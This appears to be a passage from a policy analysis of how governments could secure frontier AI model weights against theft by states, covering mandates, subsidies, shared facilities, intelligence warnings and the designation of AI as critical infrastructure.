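Under California's revenue test, a new company with billions in investment, a frontier model and few sales doesn't count as a large developer. It must still report critical incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers. The legislature reasonably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but low revenue doesn't show that a company is behind, and a foreign government deciding what to steal would look at the model rather than the company's sales.

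The EU code has a better test for this purpose. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model is openly downloadable. A state would usually gain little by stealing the exempted model.

New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. The EU code applies to companies anywhere in the world that place models on the EU market (AI Data Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But it may not cover models that a lab uses only internally, which could include a model that automates AI research.

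None of these laws would have much effect on a lab that operates entirely in another country and sells nothing in Europe or the United States. If the goal is to keep frontier models from China, covering Chinese labs would help little, since the Chinese government can presumably get their models without breaking in. A poorly protected lab in a friendly country is a more serious gap. Its government could adopt the same minimum requirements, or the United States and EU could make security a condition of access to chips or customers.

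The state laws also place security duties on developers, but cloud companies and contractors may hold copies of the weights. A mandatory minimum standard needs to make the developer responsible for every copy.

### Objections to mandates

A lab can meet every item on a security checklist and still be easy to steal from. If it fails even one check out of 100, an attacker can exploit that weakness. Regulators can reduce this risk by specifying a type of attacker and hiring skilled hackers to play that role. The EU code already calls for frequent tests of this kind, and it lets developers replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

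The quality of these tests depends on the testers and their methods. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier security testing second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Irregular, where some of the lead researchers work, would profit from both, but a mandate that relies on audits needs an agreed way to conduct them.

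Another worry is that security rules will protect large companies from competition. Suppose meeting the floor costs $50 million a year. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half of revenue for one with sales of $100 million. Exempting the smaller company would defeat the purpose if it has a frontier model, because a state may attack it. The EU code lets small companies submit less detailed reports but doesn't exempt them from its security measures. Developers can also introduce protections in stages as a model becomes more capable, which postpones the cost until the model is worth stealing. A small lab might save more by renting secure facilities that meet the floor, though it would then depend on the company that runs them.

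Labs that fear punishment may also report everything and overwhelm the agency with trivial incidents. Suppose each of five labs has one serious intrusion and 200 minor events a year, and the agency can investigate 20 reports. If the labs report everything and the agency can't tell the reports apart, it has a 2% chance of investigating any given serious case. If a clearer definition cuts the minor reports to five per lab, the chance rises to 67%. The EU code helps by accepting an incomplete first report and letting developers combine similar incidents. California and New York have the opposite problem, because their injury condition will exclude most of the reports that other labs could use.

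Finally, technical rules become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, 10²⁵ computing operations, shows how quickly a number can become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the code expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will cross the threshold within a few years. They recommended updating the code about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. California requires its Department of Technology to review its definitions every year.

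Some rules need less updating than others. The EU's exemption for models weaker than an open one adjusts automatically as open models improve. Its description of the attacker also partly adjusts, because the same €1 million buys a more dangerous operation as AI gets better at hacking. A lab that meets the code in December 2026 may therefore have to spend more each year to keep meeting it.

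## Who should receive public money and government help?

A security floor makes lab 3, which has the highest costs, pay for protection that mostly benefits others. The government or the other labs could pay instead. Economists usually advise helping the party least able to provide the good in weakest-link cases, and funding the party most able to provide it in best-shot cases.

According to *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007), rich countries have a reason to help poor ones contribute more to a public good when it depends on the smallest contribution. When it depends on the largest, they may do better to provide the good themselves and give less aid. The economist Simon Vicary observed in 1990 that helping the weakest contributors can "involve no altruism on the part of donors", because the donors benefit too.

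Smallpox is the standard weakest-link case, since the disease could spread again from any country that still had it. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, but they had to keep giving people a costly and somewhat dangerous vaccine until the disease was gone everywhere. CGD, a development think tank, estimates that the United States saves as much every 26 days as it contributed to the entire campaign.

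Satellite navigation is a best-shot case from defence. The US military built the Global Positioning System, and people all over the world use it. Paying a small country to launch a worse system would not have improved anyone's navigation.

### What it would cost to pay the right lab

In the example based on Varian's model, lab 3 stops at a prevention effort of 0.69. Each additional unit would cost it 5. If someone else pays 2.33 of that, lab 3 pays the remaining 2.67 and raises its effort to 1.32, the best level for the three labs together. Labs 1 and 2 then match it.

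Lab 1 stops at a detection level of 2.30. If someone pays two thirds of its cost, it continues to 3.40, which is again the best level for the group.

| | Prevention (weakest link) | Detection (best shot) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab to pay | Lab 3 | Lab 1 |
| Payment per unit of extra effort | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Effort | Rises from 0.69 to 1.32 | Rises from 2.30 to 3.40 |
| Chance of success | Rises from 50% to 73% | Rises from 90% to 97% |
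| Cost of the subsidy | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Gain to the other two labs | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Each subsidy costs less than the other two labs gain from it, so those labs could fund it without public money. Lab 1 gains 1.7 from better prevention, enough to pay for lab 3's subsidy by itself. Subsidizing the wrong lab is much worse value. A prevention subsidy for lab 1 would achieve nothing, and the detection work that costs 3.4 at lab 1 would cost 17.0 at lab 3.

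The detection subsidy in the table covers only effort above 2.30, so it is designed for the case where lab 1 already does the detection. If lab 2 does it instead, lab 1 gets 8.0 by relying on lab 2 and only about 7.0 by taking over. Paying two thirds of lab 1's entire cost raises its payoff from taking over to 8.5, so it takes over. That subsidy costs 2.3 instead of 0.7. If lab 1 was already doing the detection, about two thirds of the money pays for effort it would have made anyway.

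Labs that fund each other will still buy less protection than the public needs. If avoiding a theft is also worth 30 to people outside the labs, the best common effort is 2.01, and lab 2 needs a small subsidy in addition to lab 3's. The two subsidies cost about 5.1 in total and the public gains 11.0, so a government could reasonably pay for both.

The government may have to help the weakest labs, because parties who would profit from helping them don't always do it. Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that in theory nobody should have tried to free ride on the financing of smallpox eradication, because the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Yet raising the money was difficult, and the campaign very nearly failed. According to CGD, international donors provided $98 million, while the countries that still had the disease provided $200 million. Labs 1 and 2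 would get back less than twice what they paid, and each has a reason to wait for the other to pay first.

### Reasons not to pay the weakest lab

Some of the countries in Barrett's study lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox, but the least-protected frontier lab may have plenty of capacity to secure itself and prefer to spend its money on chips. A mandatory minimum security standard is a better remedy for that lab than a subsidy. Aid makes more sense when a small lab would otherwise have to close, or when a lab needs help that no company can buy, such as counterintelligence.

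Aid can also reward labs for neglecting security. Suppose lab 3 hears that the government will subsidise any effort above last year's level. If it spends nothing on security for a year, it gives up a payoff of 1.5, but the next year's subsidy also covers its first 0.69 of effort, which is worth an extra 1.6. The lab therefore recovers its loss with the first subsidy, while the other labs' efforts achieve nothing during the year of neglect. To prevent this, the government could measure every lab's security before announcing the programme, or pay only for protection above a fixed standard such as SL2.

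Either approach requires inspecting the labs, because outsiders know little about how secure they are. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own informal assessment. A programme that relied on labs' own accounts would give them a reason to understate their security when applying for aid and overstate it to customers.

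A security subsidy can also subsidize AI development. If a lab would have spent $30 million on security anyway, a $30 million security grant lets it buy $30 million more computing power. Competitors that paid for their own security would have good reason to object, and even more reason if they had funded the grant.

Finally, it might be better if the weakest lab stopped holding frontier weights. In the example, keeping lab 3 raises the best total payoff only from 11.3 to 11.4. If the public also has 30 at stake, the best total is 35.9 with lab 3 and 38.6 without it, because labs 1 and 2 can reach a much higher level of security at a lower cost. Helping lab 3 stay at the frontier is then worthwhile only if its work is worth at least 2.7 in other ways, such as lower prices or useful research.

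The model doesn't measure how large those other benefits are. A government that refuses aid to struggling labs will also end up with fewer, more powerful AI companies, which it may not want. It could instead help those labs move their weights to better-protected sites run by others.

### Grants, facilities, staff and contracts

A donor can give the weakest party money or supply the protection directly. In a common economic model, the two work equally well, and Lei and colleagues tested this with 140 students in New Zealand. The students played 30 rounds in fixed pairs of one rich and one poor player, who had 10 units of experimental money between them. In each round, they could first give something to their partner and then contribute to a weakest-link good. One group could give only cash, which the partner could keep, another could only pay towards the partner's side of the good, and a third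 could do either.

In theory, cash and direct payments should have had the same result, but with the students they did not. Cash produced more of the good when the rich player started with 6.25 and the poor one with 3.75, while direct payments produced more when they started with 8.25 and 1.75. Rich players who had a choice preferred direct payments in both cases, although this was not always in their interest.

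The experiment gives some support for direct help when the gap between labs is large. But the students differed only in wealth, while a badly protected lab may be rich but lack skilled staff or secure buildings. The stronger argument for direct help is that a lab can't easily divert a guard or a secure room to another use.

Governments can help AI labs directly by providing shared secure facilities. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the US Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already protect nuclear materials and other sensitive technology. The department's partnerships with AI companies at these laboratories have so far focused on scientific research, but the same infrastructure could be expanded to frontier AI development.

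In the Colonel Blotto game, sharing a facility makes theft less likely but may not reduce the average number of models stolen. In the earlier case, five equally protected labs with budgets of 2 each against a state's 1 had at most a 75% chance of preventing a theft. If they move into one facility and spend their combined budget of 10 there, the chance of prevention rises to 95%. But a thief who gets in may be able to take all five models instead of one. The state would then steal 0.25 models on average either way, since it has a 25% chance of stealing one from separate labs and a 5% chance of stealing five from the shared facility.

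The shared facility is a big improvement if the labs' models are close substitutes, because losing five is then not much worse than losing one. But the labs gain little by moving if each model has abilities the others lack. They would also have to trust each other's staff and the company or agency that runs the building. Thiergart doubts that frontier engineers would agree to work at a remote data centre, so most would probably need a safe way to work from elsewhere.

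Loaned staff can help sooner than a new building can. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent medical teams to Asia, which Lei and colleagues give as a typical case of aid in kind. A government could similarly send security engineers to a lab for six months. The lab would need to train its own people during that time, or its protection would decline when the engineers left.

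Governments can also help labs vet their staff. Commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past employment. A government investigation can also look into someone's finances, foreign contacts and travel, which may show that a foreign intelligence service could bribe or pressure them. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They suggest extending national security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or running a narrower check without a formal clearance. Such checks are intrusive, and a lab that requires them may lose good researchers to labs without them.

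With a conditional contract, the government pays only after an inspector confirms that a lab has reached a set level of security. This can cost much less than a subsidy for each unit of effort. Reaching a security level of 1.32 leaves lab 3 about 0.8 worse off, so a payment of slightly more than 0.8 is enough to persuade it to do so, compared with 1.5 for the subsidy in the table. The government has to know lab 3's costs fairly well to set the payment that low. The lab also has to pay for the security work in advance, which a struggling company may not be able to do.

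Governments could also offer rewards other than cash. Gekker and colleagues suggest promising to buy AI services from labs that reach a verified level of security, though this won't influence a lab that doesn't want government customers. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, which would appeal to more labs because every frontier lab needs power and data centres. But these rewards would also speed up AI development and be worth most to the labs building fastest, which aren't necessarily the least protected.

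### Inventing protection and installing it

Research on protective technology calls for a different kind of funding. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) describe research as a best-shot good when the largest effort achieves a breakthrough for everyone. If one team designs a secure chip that other labs can buy, those labs don't need to design their own. But installing the chip is a weakest-link good, because an attacking state can still steal a model from a lab that doesn't use it.

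Gekker and colleagues discuss two ideas that fit this description. Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to keep weights secure even while a model is running. A secure weight module would be a specialised device that holds the weights and resists tampering. Any lab could use a good design for either if it worked with the lab's existing machines.

Funding one team may not be enough, since research can fail. Arce and Sandler call a good "better-shot" when the best effort matters most but others still help, as when both the Salk and the Sabin polio vaccines proved useful. Suppose a working secure module is worth $1 billion to the public, and each attempt to design one costs $200 million and has an independent 60% chance of success. The first attempt is worth $600 million. A second raises the chance that at least one works to 84%, which is worth another $240 million, slightly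 more than it costs. A third adds only $96 million, so the government should fund two.

Suppose that installing the module costs each of five labs $20 million. If four install it and the state steals the weights from the fifth, the public gets almost nothing for the $400 million spent on research, so the last $20 million matters as much as the rest of the budget. A funder could refuse to start the research until every lab that holds frontier weights has agreed to install the module, or it could set aside money to help labs that can't afford it.

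Chip makers could make adoption easier by building the protection into every advanced chip, so labs would get it whenever they replaced their hardware. Older chips would remain in use for years, though. If every chip used the same design, a state that found a flaw in it could attack every lab in the same way, which is another reason to pay for a second design.

Work on SL5 has both a best-shot and a weakest-link part. The SL5 Task Force is a group of about 40 people from across the industry, which Thiergart leads with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. As of May 2025, it aimed to make it possible for US labs to deploy SL5 within three years. One task force can work out the requirements for every lab, but each lab then has to build its own defences or move somewhere that has them.

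Gekker and colleagues expect this to take longer. They estimate that private investment could get labs to SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three, but that SL5 will take at least five years and active support from national security agencies. The estimates may differ partly because the task force wants labs to have the option of SL5, which is less than having every lab protected at that level. Even so, a lab may well develop a model that a state would spend a billion dollars to steal before it can defend against such an attempt.

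Companies have little commercial reason to pay for SL5, because each further layer of protection costs more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. That is a good argument for public funding, though it also suits the commercial interests of some of the paper's lead researchers. Funding would also be hard to sustain, because a programme estimated to take five years will usually outlast the government that began it. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend multi-year funding commitments with support from both parties.

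### Intelligence agencies as detectors

An intelligence agency can find a hacking campaign without being one of its victims, either through an informant among the hackers or by watching the computers they use. A lab's security team, however good, sees only what reaches its own network.

Warnings from an intelligence agency matter most when a state attacks only one poorly protected lab. In the earlier example, that lab has a 20% chance of noticing the intruders. Suppose an agency has an independent 30% chance of learning about any campaign and always warns the lab in time. The chance of discovery then rises from 20% to 44%. When the state attacks all five labs, the agency raises the chance that someone notices from 83.6% to only 88.5%. Intelligence agencies should therefore concentrate on the campaigns that labs are least likely to detect themselves.

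Secrecy can waste much of this advantage. If only half of the agency's discoveries reach the lab in a form it can use, the chance of discovery is 32% instead of 44%. Releasing all of them would help as much as doubling the agency's 30% chance of learning about campaigns, and would probably cost far less. But the agency may lose an informant if a warning reveals how it knew. It may therefore prefer to let one theft proceed to prevent several later ones, a choice the lab being robbed would not make.

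Security clearances are meant to let agencies share such secrets safely, but Thiergart considers the US process too slow for AI companies. Many of their technical staff, including some in hard-to-fill positions, are not US citizens and so are generally ineligible. She also thinks that limiting each researcher's access to information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make researchers much less productive.

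Labs could avoid part of this problem by getting security clearances for only a few people on their security teams and relying on unclassified government warnings for everyone else. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the AI Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, could tell labs how foreign states try to recruit or deceive their employees. An agency can often describe these methods without naming the state, the victim or the source.

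Agencies can also use what they know without telling the lab everything. Gekker and colleagues propose that government hackers test labs' defences with tools and methods that private testers don't have, and report the weaknesses they find. The agency would still have to hide its most sensitive tools from the lab, and the lab would have to let government hackers near its most valuable property. The country's best attackers would then help improve its least-protected lab, where their work would do the most to prevent theft.

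Even so, the government does not reliably detect intrusions. US agencies missed the SolarWinds operation even though it reached several of their own networks. An agency is best treated as one more good team that can see things the labs' teams can't.

### Critical infrastructure and the dispute over who leads

The US government gives special help to 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In an August 2026 report, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI as another (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Their AI sector would include model weights and frontier designs, along with data centres, AI chips and the platforms that deliver AI services.

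Designation affects how federal agencies use their limited resources. It can give companies security software, tailored threat intelligence and help after an attack, often free of charge. Kelly and Maksimov stress that an attack on a few widely used models could cause problems across several industries at once. Their argument is about keeping services running, which needs different defences from keeping weights secret. For example, a second copy of a model can help a lab recover from an outage, but it also gives a thief another target.

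The proposed sector also includes many more companies than the labs whose models a state would want to steal. If federal teams spread their time over hundreds of data centre operators and chip suppliers, they may have little left for the weakest frontier lab. Designation would fit the weakest-link advice better if the agency in charge ranked companies by the value of what a thief could take and how badly they protect it.

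Kelly and Maksimov want CISA to lead. Maksimov told Johnson that the agency already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that affect several industries. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to get critical infrastructure status eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. But he predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads on AI security. The space and cloud computing industries have also asked for critical infrastructure status.

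The White House has so far taken a different approach. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that a presidential memo in June 2026 told these agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries and to work more closely with AI companies. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the AI task force that President Trump announced in October, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, wrote that the task force would have to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet.

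Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators because it does not include CISA. The government's small centre for assessing the safety of new AI models is poorly placed to take on that role. It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

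A single lead agency may be the wrong goal. Arce and Sandler conclude that institutions designed for goods that depend most on the smallest efforts won't necessarily suit goods that depend most on the largest efforts. In their three-player example of the second kind, the group does best when two players contribute fully and the third contributes nothing. A programme for detection or research can therefore work with a few willing and capable labs, while one for prevention has to reach every lab with a model worth stealing.

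The director of national intelligence is well placed to get secret warnings released to labs, and the Department of Energy has the experience to run secure facilities, but neither is an obvious choice to visit the least-protected company each month and check whether it has used its aid properly. CISA could do that, but it would need more AI experts and the authority to withhold money from a lab that doesn't improve.
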